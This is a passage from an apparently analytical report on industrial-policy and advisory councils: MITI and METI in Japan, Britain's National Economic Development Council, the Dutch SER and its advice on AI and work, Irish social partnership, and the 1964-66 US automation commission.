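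The most important of these councils, the Industrial Structure Council, was set up only in 1964. Until then MITI had no worked-out theory of what it was doing, and until the 1970s only two of its senior career officials had doctorates in economics. From the 1970s the council's published reports served as long-term "visions" of the industries Japan should move towards. The 1971 vision favoured knowledge-intensive industries over heavy ones, two years before the first oil crisis made energy-intensive industry much less attractive. The visions were not binding, but banks and manufacturers could read them as a guide to where official help would go.

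Officials retired between about 50 and 55, and many then took senior posts in companies, banks and public corporations, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". A former official could explain the ministry's wishes to a firm and the firm's problems to the ministry. The practice also gave serving officials a reason not to antagonise future employers. Parliament had less influence over them. Civil servants drafted nearly all legislation, and between 1955 and the time Johnson wrote, the Diet had amended the budget only once. MITI was therefore better insulated from parliament than from business. But it was not independent in the sense used for advisory bodies, because it was part of the government whose policy it would have had to criticise.

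### The agency that wrote the plans

A different body, the Economic Planning Agency, wrote Japan's national plans. Its head sat on the ministerial committee that approved the currency budget, but the agency issued no permits itself. In talks over the budget for the first half of 1958, the agency and the finance ministry wanted a larger budget, in line with the long-term economic plan. MITI wanted a smaller one because several industries had surplus goods. The final budget was $1,628 million, slightly less than the previous half-year's $1,652 million.

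| Question | MITI, around 1960 | Economic Planning Agency, around 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, as a full ministry | Statute, as an agency under the prime minister |
| Appointment and dismissal | The prime minister chose the minister, but career officials ran the ministry | The prime minister chose the head, who sat in the cabinet |
| Funding | State budget | State budget |
| Choice of questions | Mostly its own | The cabinet asked for plans |
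| Members | Career officials, advised by councils with business members | Officials, many on loan from other ministries |
| Powers | Import permits, technology licences, influence over cheap loans | None over firms |
| Duty to respond | Did not apply, since MITI took the decisions itself | None, and ministries could ignore a plan that the cabinet had adopted |

The agency's best-known plan dates from 1960, when the new prime minister, Ikeda Hayato, promised to double national income within ten years. That required growth of about 7.2% a year, but the economy grew faster and reached the goal in about seven years.

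The plan still had a large effect on firms. Johnson credits Ikeda's governments with creating the favourable long-term expectations that drove private investment. After the rush to expand that Kindleberger described, growth slowed sharply. In the production index that Johnson reprints, iron and steel output rose by 26% in 1961 and did not grow in 1962. Overall manufacturing growth fell from 20% to 8%.

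Firms had overbuilt even though the official forecast turned out to be too low. The forecast led each company to expect a bigger market but did not settle which companies would supply it, so each tried to secure its share first. MITI's rules probably made things worse, since years of allocating materials by capacity had taught firms that being large was an advantage. Much of the new capacity was eventually used, because manufacturing output in 1970 was more than three and a half times its 1960 level. The overinvestment led to a few years of idle plant and weak prices, which was serious for steelmakers with debts but minor for a country growing that fast.

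### Losing the levers

By the time of the income-doubling plan, MITI was already losing control over imports. European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958, which weakened the case for rationing, and other countries pressed Japan to open up. In June 1960 the cabinet promised to put 80% of the import budget on the automatic list within three years. The share rose from 38% in the first half of 1960 to about 75% by the end of 1962, and stayed there through 1963. The foreign currency budget ended in 1964.

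MITI tried to replace its permits with a new law. The Special Measures Bill of 1962 and 1963 would have let the government designate certain industries, such as cars and special steels. Officials, firms and banks would then have agreed on mergers and investment in those industries, with some protection from competition law. Banks did not want officials involved in their lending, and many industrialists remembered wartime controls. The bill reached the Diet in 1963 but never came to a vote. Amaya Naohiro, a senior MITI official, later thought it failed because it made explicit what industry had long accepted as implicit. He may be right, but firms also had less reason to accept new powers when the old ones were ending.

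MITI kept issuing guidance after the bill failed, and the guidance worked best where the ministry still had some control over imports. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused to follow MITI's advice to limit steel output. MITI threatened to restrict the company's coking coal imports, and Sumitomo gave way. As the remaining quotas disappeared, officials depended more on firms agreeing with them. French planners had similarly lost influence over the steel industry once it no longer needed public money.

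### Did MITI cause the growth?

Johnson argued that MITI was essential to explaining the speed and form of Japan's growth. In his account, the ministry chose strategic industries, protected them while they were weak and pushed firms to invest in them, without replacing the market. The evidence is strongest on the direction of industrial change. Between the first half of the 1950s and the first half of the 1960s, textiles fell from about 30% of Japan's exports to 8%, while machinery rose from 14% to 39%.

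Johnson admitted that he could not prove any industry would have failed to grow without help. He proposed comparing an industry's actual path with an imaginary "policy-off" path, and cited a scholar who had calculated the gap for cars. But someone has to make up the imaginary path. Johnson also relied on a comparison with France, West Germany and Italy, which shared many of Japan's advantages but had governments that intervened less. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of intervention from the effects of their other differences.

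Hugh Patrick, an economist whom Johnson criticised, thought that Japan's growth came mainly from private firms responding to quite free markets. Patrick conceded that increases in labour and capital, and their movement to better uses, left more than 40% of the growth in output unexplained. Imported technology or better management could also account for that remainder, so it is not evidence of MITI's influence.

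In *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; journal version 1996), Beason and Weinstein tested the claim across industries. They reasoned that labour and capital move in response to differences in treatment, so a government "picks winners" only if it treats some industries better than others. For each sector and year, they measured how far state loans, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection departed from the average for all sectors. They then checked whether sectors that received better treatment had faster productivity growth one year and five years later.

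Productivity growth here means the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Suppose an industry's output grows by 10%, its workforce by 2% and its capital by 14%, and wages take 60% of its income. The added inputs account for 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14, or 6.8 percentage points, and productivity accounts for the other 3.2. An industry that grows only because the state steers money into it can have fast output growth but no productivity growth.

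Beason and Weinstein found that disproportionate support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors where expansion brought no economies of scale. They found no evidence that support raised productivity. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, summarises a further finding that support did draw labour and capital into the favoured industries. These were often industries with political influence. The results held when the economists left out one sector at a time, so they did not depend on a single heavily subsidised industry.

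Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate who consulted Weinstein on the data, repeated the test for the 1990s with 180 observations. Electrical machinery had the fastest productivity growth, at 8.0% a year, and a slightly below-average share of state loans. Mining paid a tax rate about 14 percentage points below the average, and its productivity fell by 1.6% a year. None of the three kinds of support he tested had a statistically significant link with later productivity growth. When he excluded mining, tax relief appeared to help, but he suspected an error because the tax records combined fast-growing electrical machinery with struggling general machinery. The link lost its significance when he removed the whole machinery group. MITI had lost most of its old powers by the 1990s, so these figures are better evidence about the politics of subsidies than about the boom years.

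The tests are open to several objections. If a government supports an industry because it is in trouble, support and slow growth will go together even if the help works. This is Rodrik's general objection, and using support from earlier years reduces the problem but does not remove it. The measures also leave out technology licences and administrative guidance, which Johnson considered central. Comparing each sector with the average cannot detect a benefit that reached every sector, such as greater confidence in growth, and cannot easily detect benefits that passed from one sector to another. If subsidised steel made cars cheaper, for example, the gain would appear in the car industry's figures.

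*Trade and Growth*, a later paper that Weinstein co-wrote, examined Japan and Korea and called the idea that protection nurtured competitive firms "seriously erroneous" as an account of productivity growth. The strongest evidence in MITI's favour concerns exports and investment. Okazaki and Korenaga found that linking permits to exports raised the wool industry's exports. Ronald McKinnon, commenting on their paper, thought this mostly made up for an overvalued yen, which had made exporting look less profitable than it was. On his view, a better exchange rate would have raised exports without the permits.

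Johnson and his critics are partly arguing about different effects of MITI: its influence on where investment went and its contribution to productivity. A ministry can speed up a country's move from textiles to machinery without making any industry more efficient than it would otherwise have become. MITI's influence on investment is fairly well supported, but its contribution to productivity is not. Once a country has finished catching up, it needs industrial policy to raise productivity.

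### Three bets on the future

In the early 1960s MITI believed that Japan had too many car makers for any to match the scale of the American firms. In 1961 it proposed sorting them into three groups, for mass-market cars, very small cars and specialised models, and discouraging newcomers. The Special Measures Bill would have helped to enforce this. Honda, which then made motorcycles, hurried to release its first small truck and sports car in 1963, before a law could shut it out. After the bill failed, MITI encouraged mergers. Nissan absorbed the smaller Prince company in 1966, but most other companies stayed separate.

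The plan needed no large budget, but it would have kept companies out of the market, including Honda, which became one of the world's largest car makers. MITI was right that scale mattered, but it underestimated how many firms could reach it through exports and how much rivalry would improve their cars. Its earlier protection, however, may have helped the industry as a whole by keeping foreign cars out while these firms were learning.

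MITI's joint research project on memory chips, which ran from 1976 to 1980, was more successful. Officials and firms feared that IBM was about to use chips far denser than any that Japan could make. Five rivals, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, took part in the project, which cost about ¥70 billion. The government contributed about ¥30 billion, which the firms had to repay if they made enough profit. About a hundred researchers worked in a shared laboratory on common problems such as printing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals. Each firm designed and sold its own chips.

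By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips. The project was not the only cause, since the firms were investing heavily themselves and the national telephone company ran its own research programme. But the project's design was sensible, because everyone knew roughly what the next chips had to do, all five firms needed the same tools, and they still had to compete for customers. The lead did not last, and Armstrong and Urata describe a decline in the 2000s, when production moved overseas and Japan lost its most advanced manufacturing.

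Through the Fifth Generation computer project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, the Japanese state bet on a particular form of AI. The project's designers expected future computers to reason with knowledge written as facts and rules, an approach called logic programming. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is Carla's father, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, such a computer can work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother. With thousands of rules, the number of combinations to check becomes enormous, so the project built special machines in which many processors searched at once.

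The Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and involved around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum lists five models of the project's parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors. The engineers built what they had set out to build, but few people wanted it. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure and notes that the software attracted little interest even after MITI gave it away.

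Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answer that the project was publicly funded basic research for the international community and never aimed at commercial success. It did reasonably well by that standard, since it trained engineers and produced working parallel machines. But this defence has the same weakness as Massé's account of French plans, because almost any outcome can count as a success if the aim is broad enough.

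MITI saw early that AI would matter and would need many processors working in parallel, but it chose the wrong method. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that special machines for logic lost their advantage, and the AI systems that later spread through the economy learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by experts. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, part of the project's own final evaluation, the computer scientist Philip Treleaven considered the plan the most valuable part. The organisers had gathered leading experts, collected information from around the world, built a consensus and passed the results to industry. This was a good way to learn what the experts believed in 1982, but their agreement did not justify putting most of the money into one approach.

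The chip project and the Fifth Generation project used similar methods, and differed mainly in how well anyone understood the goal. Johnson thought that systems like Japan's did well when the country agreed on its goals and the problems were routine, but drifted when something unfamiliar happened, as Japan's did after the currency and oil shocks of the early 1970s. Japan also kept pursuing growth long after the damage from pollution was widely known.

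### What METI has kept since 2021

METI began a more active industrial policy in 2021, after about two decades in which governments had left restructuring mostly to firms. METI still uses the old consultative method, and its *Committee on New Direction of Economic and Industrial Policies*, under the Industrial Structure Council, publishes regular reports. The 2025 report estimated the economy and industrial structure Japan should aim for by 2040 so that firms could plan with more confidence, much as the earlier visions had done.

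The government has also gone back to choosing industries. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's growth strategy names 17 strategic fields, including AI, chips and shipbuilding. According to *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy (June 24, 2026)* (Nagahama, 2026), the strategy covers 62 products and technologies and anticipates more than ¥370 trillion of public and private investment by fiscal 2040. That is about ¥25 trillion a year, or nearly 4% of Japan's 2025 output.

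METI cannot ration dollars or block a firm's purchase of a foreign patent as MITI did, so it relies much more on subsidies. Armstrong and Urata report that the chip industry received ¥3.9 trillion in the three years to April 2024, with conditions attached. About ¥1.2 trillion went to bring the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to Kumamoto, where it makes older types of chip with proven methods. Another ¥920 billion, about seventeen times the cost of the Fifth Generation project without adjusting for inflation, went to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make some of the world's most advanced chips by 2027. Armstrong and Urata regard TSMC's plant as close to the old catch-up policy and Rapidus as a much riskier bet at the technological frontier. They also warn that the government may find it hard to stop paying if Rapidus misses its targets.

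METI's *Fourth Report of the Committee on New Direction* (2025) attributes a recent recovery in investment and wages partly to "aggressive" industrial policy and partly to the private sector and changes in the wider economy. As with Johnson's history, the ministry's share of the recovery is hard to measure.

METI (2026) wants to rebuild the institutions that support the economy, with AI at their core, and lists changes in employment among the subjects to address. However, its experience and tools mostly concern investment and competitiveness. Another ministry handles labour and welfare, and a headquarters under the prime minister is responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

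## Councils of employers, unions and government in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands gave unions a permanent seat beside employers, whereas French unions mostly stayed out of the planning commissions and MITI's councils gave little room to anyone outside business. Britain's National Economic Development Council met from 1962 until the government abolished it in 1992. The Dutch Social and Economic Council (SER) dates from 1950, and in autumn 2026 the cabinet asked it for new advice that covers AI. Both councils were advisory, so a difference in powers cannot explain why only the Dutch one survived.

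### Britain's council and the National Plan

Britain's Conservative government turned to planning because it feared falling behind its neighbours. Officials' figures from May 1961, reproduced by History & Policy, showed output per worker growing by 2.0% a year in Britain, 3.3% in France and 5.1% in Germany. Ministers borrowed the French commissariat's method of bringing firms and officials together, but added a standing council at the top, which union leaders agreed to join. According to Hansard (1962), the Chancellor, who heads the Treasury, asked the council to examine the economy's performance and plans, find the obstacles to faster growth, and seek agreement on how to improve. An office of economists served the council, and committees nicknamed "little Neddies" did similar work for individual industries.

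After Labour won the 1964 election, Harold Wilson created a Department of Economic Affairs to promote growth and put his deputy, George Brown, in charge. Brown moved the council's planning staff into the new department. The Spectator (1975) judged that the council therefore had no part in the National Plan that followed, although Brown still reported to it. The new Chancellor was not to be a member, so employers and unions would no longer meet the minister responsible for taxes and the pound at the council. An opposition MP objected that the council needed the Chancellor to deal with the financial situation (Hansard, 1964).

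The Department of Economic Affairs' *The National Plan* (1965) set a target of raising output by a quarter by 1970, or about 3.8% a year from 1964. The white paper *Public Expenditure Planning And Control* (1966) states that, as part of the plan, the government had limited public spending growth to an average of 4.25% a year. Exports had to grow by 5.25% a year to pay for the extra imports. The day before the cabinet discussed the draft, the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, asked Wilson whether the export figure would be "credible and convincing", according to The Independent's *Utopian idealism gives way to economic reality*.

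### How the defence of the pound overrode the plan

Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80, and Wilson's government refused to devalue. At a fixed rate, fast growth can cause a shortage of foreign currency, because rising incomes increase imports immediately, while exports catch up later, if at all. People who expect a devaluation then sell their pounds, and the Bank of England has to buy them with its reserves. A government can respond by borrowing abroad, devaluing, or cutting spending at home, which reduces imports but also slows growth.

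The planners expected slow growth at first because they knew the balance of payments was weak. But if output grows by 2% in each of the first two years, it must grow by 4.7% in each of the next four to reach 25% in total.

In May 1966 a seamen's strike disrupted trade. The Bank of England (1966) recorded that news of its reserve losses that month led to more selling of sterling around the first weekend in June. New international credit, announced on 13 June, gave some relief. On 28 June Brown told MPs that the plan remained the basis of the government's strategy (Hansard, 1966). A week later he wrote to Wilson in confidence about the council's next meeting (Brown, 1966, *Failure of National Plan*). He expected questions about the 25% target and proposed to answer that difficulties, especially abroad, had prolonged the slow early years.

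Selling of sterling soon resumed. The Bank raised its lending rate to 7% on 14 July, and on 20 July Wilson announced higher taxes, tighter limits on buying by instalments, cuts in public investment and a freeze on pay and prices. Six days later, Brown told MPs that the government was reconsidering the projections for 1970 and that he would discuss the position with the council on 3 August (Hansard, 1966). Employers and unions would therefore discuss the plan's future two weeks after ministers had made the decision that wrecked it.

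A 1967 pamphlet from the Fabian Society, a left-wing research group, argued that a loss of confidence in sterling, not an overstrained economy, had prompted the measures. By this account, the plan failed because ministers cared more about the exchange rate than about the growth target. They had to devalue anyway, to $2.40 in November 1967. France had devalued in 1958 and continued planning. Neither Britain's council nor Brown's department could decide to devalue without the Prime Minister and the Treasury.

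Brown had told industrialists to keep aiming at the plan's objectives while the government reviewed it, according to Hansard's *National Plan review*. Firms that followed this advice risked building too much capacity. Lobster's *Historical Notes* puts average growth under the Labour government at just under 2.5% a year, or about 16% over six years. A factory built to meet a 25% rise in demand would have run at about 93% of capacity if its market grew by 16%. The government closed the Department of Economic Affairs in 1969.

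### When ministers stopped wanting agreements

Governments still wanted unions to restrain pay, but increasingly negotiated with them outside the council. By 1975, in The Spectator's view, ministers, the employers' confederation (CBI) and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) no longer discussed anything important at the council because they had other places to talk. The sector committees continued to produce research, for example on the cost of staff turnover to firms. The magazine scorned these reports, but firms could act on them without any change in national policy.

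Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, wanted to reduce inflation by controlling money and credit and to weaken the unions by law. It no longer needed the unions to agree to pay restraint, so it had little reason to offer them anything in return. By October 1983 Thatcher was discussing the "Future of NEDO", the office of the National Economic Development Council, with her Chancellor, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's list of declassified files. In June 1988, *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on the National Economic Development Council* (Major, 1988) reported that the Chancellor had last attended a council meeting in January, when the agenda included a report from the knitting industry.

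Norman Lamont abolished the council in June 1992, during a recession. It had few defenders left in the parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1992). Lamont said that "producer interests" had dominated it from the start, that its members could not represent the whole of industry or the workforce, and that its public meetings had become political theatre. The CBI's director general welcomed the decision. Edward Heath, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed anything that took the Treasury out of the way. On the left, Dennis Skinner objected to union leaders "supping claret" with bosses.

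John Smith, Labour's economic spokesman, thought the government was punishing the office for reports that exposed Britain's weaknesses in training, electronics and engineering. Lamont praised the office's staff but blamed the council's discussions, which he thought had contributed little to policy. The office was small, with about 100 staff and an annual cost of just over £5.5 million. The council had no statutory basis, so Lamont could end it by announcing the decision. He later told MPs that he had received only a few letters about it.

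### The Dutch council

The SER has equal numbers of employers' representatives, union representatives and "crown members", who are independent experts appointed by the government. Crown members have often included the head of the central bank and the director of the planning bureau, the state's economic forecasting office. They can challenge figures that suit one side, and they make it harder for employers and unions to make deals at the taxpayer's expense. Ministers are not members, so a hostile minister can ignore the council's advice but cannot disrupt its meetings by staying away.

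| Question | British council, 1962 to 1992 | Dutch council since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in statute | Act of parliament |
| Appointment and dismissal | Ministers, after employers' and union bodies put forward their own people | Employers' and union federations choose their members, and the government appoints the experts |
| Funding | Government grant | A levy on firms for most of its history |
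| Choice of questions | Ministers, the council and its office | Mostly the cabinet, though the council may advise unasked |
| Members | Ministers, employers, unions and a few others | Employers, unions and independent experts, in equal numbers |
| Powers | None | None over policy, though it helps to carry out a few laws |
| Duty to respond | None | Cabinets reply to parliament, often late |

No law obliges a Dutch cabinet to follow the council's advice, but ignoring unanimous advice is politically difficult, because a minister faces opposition from both employers and unions and cannot dismiss the proposal as one side's demand. Dutch governments are coalitions, and their parties usually have ties to both groups. The employer and union federations also negotiate the collective agreements that cover most Dutch workers, so they can help carry out what they recommend or make it fail. If the council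 is divided, ministers can choose the side they prefer.

Until 1995 Dutch cabinets had to consult the council on major social and economic measures, which guaranteed it a hearing but also let it delay decisions. Disability insurance did much to discredit this arrangement. Employers and unions helped to run the scheme, and firms used it to lay off older workers on generous terms. By the early 1990s around 900,000 people were receiving the benefit. The council could not agree on a solution when the cabinet asked for one, and ministers pushed through cuts despite large protests. A parliamentary inquiry in 1993 criticised the way employers and unions had run social insurance, and parliament ended the duty to consult two years later. Cabinets have kept asking for the council's advice, so its influence did not depend mainly on that duty.

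### A labour-market opinion, from advice to law

The council's unanimous advice of June 2021 on the labour market shows how it reaches a compromise. Many people in the Netherlands had temporary, on-call or self-employed work. Unions wanted more permanent jobs, while employers wanted to be able to adjust when orders fell. The council proposed to replace on-call contracts with contracts for a minimum number of hours, limit agency work, and presume that self-employed people on low hourly rates were really employees. In return, a firm in temporary difficulty would be allowed to cut its staff's hours by up to a fifth. Workers would keep their full pay, and the state would reimburse the firm for most of the wages for the lost hours.

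Suppose a firm with 50 full-time workers loses a fifth of its orders. Under the old system, it might keep its 40 permanent staff and let its ten temporary workers go. Under the proposal, all 50 could work four days instead of five, which would give the firm the same amount of labour. The unions would gain job security for the ten, the employers would keep trained staff, and the taxpayer would bear most of the cost.

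The parties were still negotiating a coalition when the advice appeared, and in their agreement that December they promised reform along the same lines. The new cabinet followed with a package of measures in 2023. Turning the package into law took longer, and the SER pressed for progress in its *Brief aan verkiezingsprogrammacommissies*, a letter to the people writing the parties' election manifestos.

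An independent commission under Hans Borstlap had recommended many similar changes in January 2020. The council's contribution was to get employers and unions to accept a version of them. The commission had also wanted to make permanent contracts easier to change or end, but the council largely left the dismissal rules alone, which suited people who already had permanent jobs.

### Ireland: analysis before bargaining

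In the mid-1980s Ireland was in a debt crisis. The Irish Times' *20 years of social partnership agreements, 1987-2007* gives unemployment as 15% and the national debt ratio as 115%. The National Economic and Social Council's *A strategy for development 1986-1990* (1986) set out a strategy for growth, jobs and the public finances. The council brought employers, unions and senior civil servants together to analyse policy rather than to bargain. The next government, under Charles Haughey, negotiated a national agreement with unions, employers and farmers. The signatories wrote in the Department of the Taoiseach's *Programme for National Recovery* (1987) that the council's study had set out the principles for their efforts.

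The agreement limited pay rises to 2.5% a year for three years and included £225 million of tax cuts, or about £200 for each of the roughly 1.1 million people in work. For someone who pays a third of any extra earnings in tax, a £200 tax cut is worth as much as a £300 pay rise. Workers could therefore accept smaller rises, which slowed the growth of employers' costs, while the state gave up revenue.

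Eurofound, the EU's research agency on work, reports that the consensus in Ireland developed largely in the council, while a separate body negotiated the programmes and monitored how the parties carried them out. This let employers and unions agree on the size of the debt before either had to offer a concession. But they already had reasons to settle. In October 1986, *Need "Plan for National Recovery" to Which All Give Commitment* (Connellan, 1986) called for a shared recovery plan on behalf of Irish industry. The Irish case shows that shared analysis can come before a pay and tax agreement, but not that the analysis caused it. Britain's council had also produced shared analysis, and the 1966 crisis still ended the government's plan.

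Further Irish agreements followed for two decades. In Haughey's own account, *Social Partnership* on charlesjhaughey.ie, partnership was the bedrock of the recovery, though other factors helped. The system broke down in 2009, when the government, facing a new financial crisis, cut public-sector pay instead of offering tax cuts in return for wage restraint.

### What the Dutch council advised on AI

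In January 2024 the Dutch cabinet asked the SER how AI could raise productivity, how it would affect the quality of work, and what to do about possible disruption to jobs and incomes. The council answered sixteen months later in *AI en werk* (2025). It declined to predict the future and argued that the effects would depend largely on the choices people made in developing and using AI.

The council wanted government and business to invest more in AI, raise total research spending to 3% of national output, and help small firms adopt the technology. It said employers should involve workers early, train them, and give human supervisors of AI systems enough time and authority to intervene. It also said employers and unions could make AI a subject for collective agreements, so that more agreements would cover retraining or redundancy terms. The council asked for more frequent monitoring and promised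 to hold its own yearly discussion of AI's effects on the economy and the labour market.

The council's most forward-looking advice was to prepare for outcomes that nobody could yet forecast. It thought AI might suddenly disrupt some occupations and send many people to the social security system at once, so it asked the government for a scenario study of whether the system could cope. It wanted a similar study of taxes and allowances in case income shifted from workers to owners of capital, with some of that income leaving the country. But the council did not say which taxes should rise or which benefits should change, probably because employers and unions would find that much harder to agree on than training. The text, though fairly cautious, went to the minister before the members' parliament of the FNV, the largest union federation, had been able to decide on it.

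MPs in the lower house questioned a minister about the advice five days after its publication (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The MP Joost Sneller said he read in it great concern about the lack of pace. In February 2026 the cabinet had still not sent its reply, although officials in the departments most involved had already agreed on it, according to a ministry note (Dutch government, 2026). In April a motion by Kathmann and Patijn (2026) proposed that ministers draw up AI plans for each sector with the council, employers and workers. The cabinet published its reply, *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), on 6 November, almost three years after the original request. It opened by stressing the need for Dutch and European AI capacity and acknowledging new questions about the quality of work.

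### Slow, and good to insiders?

The delay on AI was long, but not the longest.

| Subject of the advice | Council gave advice | Cabinet replied | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways of organising work | March 2023 | July 2025 | 28 months |
| AI and work | May 2025 | November 2026 | 17 months |
| Health and safety at work | July 2025 | December 2025 | 5 months |
| Labour migration | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months |
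| Work for newcomers | September 2026 | October 2026 | 5 weeks |

These five cases are not a representative sample, and a quick reply may contain little of substance. The first reply on labour migration, from the Dutch cabinet (2026), also left large choices for the next cabinet to consider. The council can be slow too. The Dutch cabinet (2025) noted that ministers had requested the advice on organising work in June 2020, so that exchange took five years. In the AI case, however, the cabinet took longer to reply than the council had taken to write the advice. Even when a council brings employers and unions together, it can still have to wait for ministries to agree among themselves.

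Cabinets can also accept the cheaper parts of an opinion and put off the rest. Van Elst (2026) reported in *SER* that the cabinet had adopted many of the council's recommendations on care but postponed a decision on extending care leave. The council pointed to the number of recommendations the cabinet had adopted, while the FNV called the response disappointing.

Good evidence supports the charge that such councils protect insiders. Lamont's complaint about producer interests resembles Kindleberger's worry that French planning meetings could turn into collusion. In the Netherlands, the disability scheme served firms and their older workers at taxpayers' expense. AI raises the same problem, because the young Americans whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied lost ground mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Someone who has not been hired has no works council and usually no union. The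 SER noticed that AI could take over the tasks of interns and junior staff, but its main safeguards, early involvement and retraining, help people who already have jobs.

Defenders reply that agreements reached this way last. SER's *Naar een akkoord dat verbindt* (2026), a November column by the council's chair, Kim Putters, called for a new agreement that would survive changes of cabinet and recalled the Wassenaar agreement of 1982, in which unions accepted pay restraint in exchange for talks on shorter hours. But employers and unions negotiated the Wassenaar agreement through the Labour Foundation, which they run themselves, not through the SER. Durability is also weak evidence of quality. The disability scheme lasted for decades partly because the people who could have changed it benefited from it.

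Governments that bypass the unions do not always save time. In 2026 the Dutch minority cabinet planned cuts to social security, and the unions stayed away from talks for eight months. They returned in October, after the cabinet had dropped the cuts. According to EenVandaag's *'Polder' terug in het Catshuis* (2026), the parties broadly agreed that unemployment and disability insurance needed to change, but not on how or who should pay.

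## The United States automation commission of 1964 to 1966

The United States has no equivalent of the Dutch council, but in 1964 Congress brought employers, union leaders and academics together to write a single report on whether machines were about to take over most work. Their commission is the closest precedent for one on AI and jobs.

### The scare and the law

A Ford executive coined the word "automation" in 1946, according to Holmes (2024), in *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation*, a review of Jerry Prout's history of the debate. By the early 1960s, fear of automation was widespread. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a 1963 photograph in Life magazine of a machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. In March 1964, a group that included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that a "cybernation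 revolution" would leave people without work. McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

Unemployment figures gave some support to the fear of automation. The rate had been 2.9% in 1953 and 4.3% in 1957, both good years for the economy, and was still about 5% in the summer of 1964. Farms employed 8.2 million people in 1947 and 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) calls the two camps expansionists, who blamed weak demand, and structuralists, who blamed automation.

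In August 1964 *Public Law 88-444* (1964) created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Congress asked it to assess the pace of technological change, identify the jobs and regions likely to lose workers over the next ten years, find unmet needs that new technology could serve, and recommend laws. The president appointed fourteen members from outside government, with the Senate's consent, including equal numbers from business and labour. The commission could hold hearings, commission studies and request information from any federal agency, but could not allocate money or give orders. The law capped its budget at $1 million, required a final report by 1 January 1966, and dissolved the commission thirty days after that report, which no one was required to answer.

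Howard Bowen, an economist and university president, chaired the commission. Other members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the heads of Polaroid and Texas Instruments. Thomas Watson of IBM joined in July 1965 after another member died. He dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them. The Senate did not confirm the original members until late January 1965, so they had about eleven months for their work.

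### Why the commission blamed weak demand

The commission published its conclusions in February 1966 in *Technology and the American Economy*. Its central argument was that output must grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in average working hours, just to keep unemployment steady. Higher productivity means that fewer hours are needed to make the same output, while a growing labour force means that more people want work. The commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by about 0.35%, so output would have to grow by about 4.35% a year. If it grew by 3.5%, a rate the United States had seldom exceeded for long, unemployment would rise by almost a percentage point every year.

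The commission argued that slow growth in demand had raised unemployment in the 1950s. Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. Another 0.4 points a year in the second period would have stopped unemployment from rising. The members wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work": it determined which workers lost their jobs, but total demand determined how many stayed unemployed and for how long.

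A technological revolution would also have shown up in productivity. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year afterwards, which cut the time it took to double from 36 years to about 22. The members considered this a substantial acceleration but no sharp break, and outside farming the rise was only from 2% to 2.5%. A study of 20 major innovations, prepared for the commission, found that the time between a discovery and recognition of its commercial potential had fallen from 30 years before the First World War to nine after the Second. Another five years usually passed before a product reached the market, so most technologies that would matter by 1975 should already have been visible.

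Productivity is a crude measure of technology, as Bell admitted when he defended the same view in The New York Review of Books in 1965. The effects of a 1964 tax cut were better evidence. If automation had made less educated workers unemployable, extra spending should have done little for them. Yet in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and reach the people at the back only when they need more staff. War spending was also rising by late 1965, so the tax cut was not the only cause of the fall in unemployment, but both raised demand.

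### Proposals and dissents

The commission's first recommendation was to keep demand high enough to cut unemployment to 3.5% or less by early 1967. For the people employers would hire last, it proposed public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It estimated that this work could eventually employ 5.3 million people, and suggested starting with 500,000 jobs for $2 billion, or $4,000 per job.

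The commission also asked Congress to study an income floor through a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose incomes are too low to be taxed. Suppose a family can earn $3,500 tax-free but earns only $500. If the government pays 14% of the unused $3,000, the family receives $420. If the family earns another $1,000, the payment falls to $280, so the family keeps $860 of the extra earnings. Under the welfare rules of the time, it could lose benefits equal to the whole $1,000. A 14% payment would have been far too small to live on, and the more generous schemes the commission mentioned would have cost over $20 billion a year.

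Business and union leaders both signed these proposals. Johnson had also specially asked for advice on working hours, which unions wanted to shorten so that more people could share the available work. But after long debate, the members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation on this. This fits Banks's view that such councils are better at agreeing on a problem than on reforms with clear losers.

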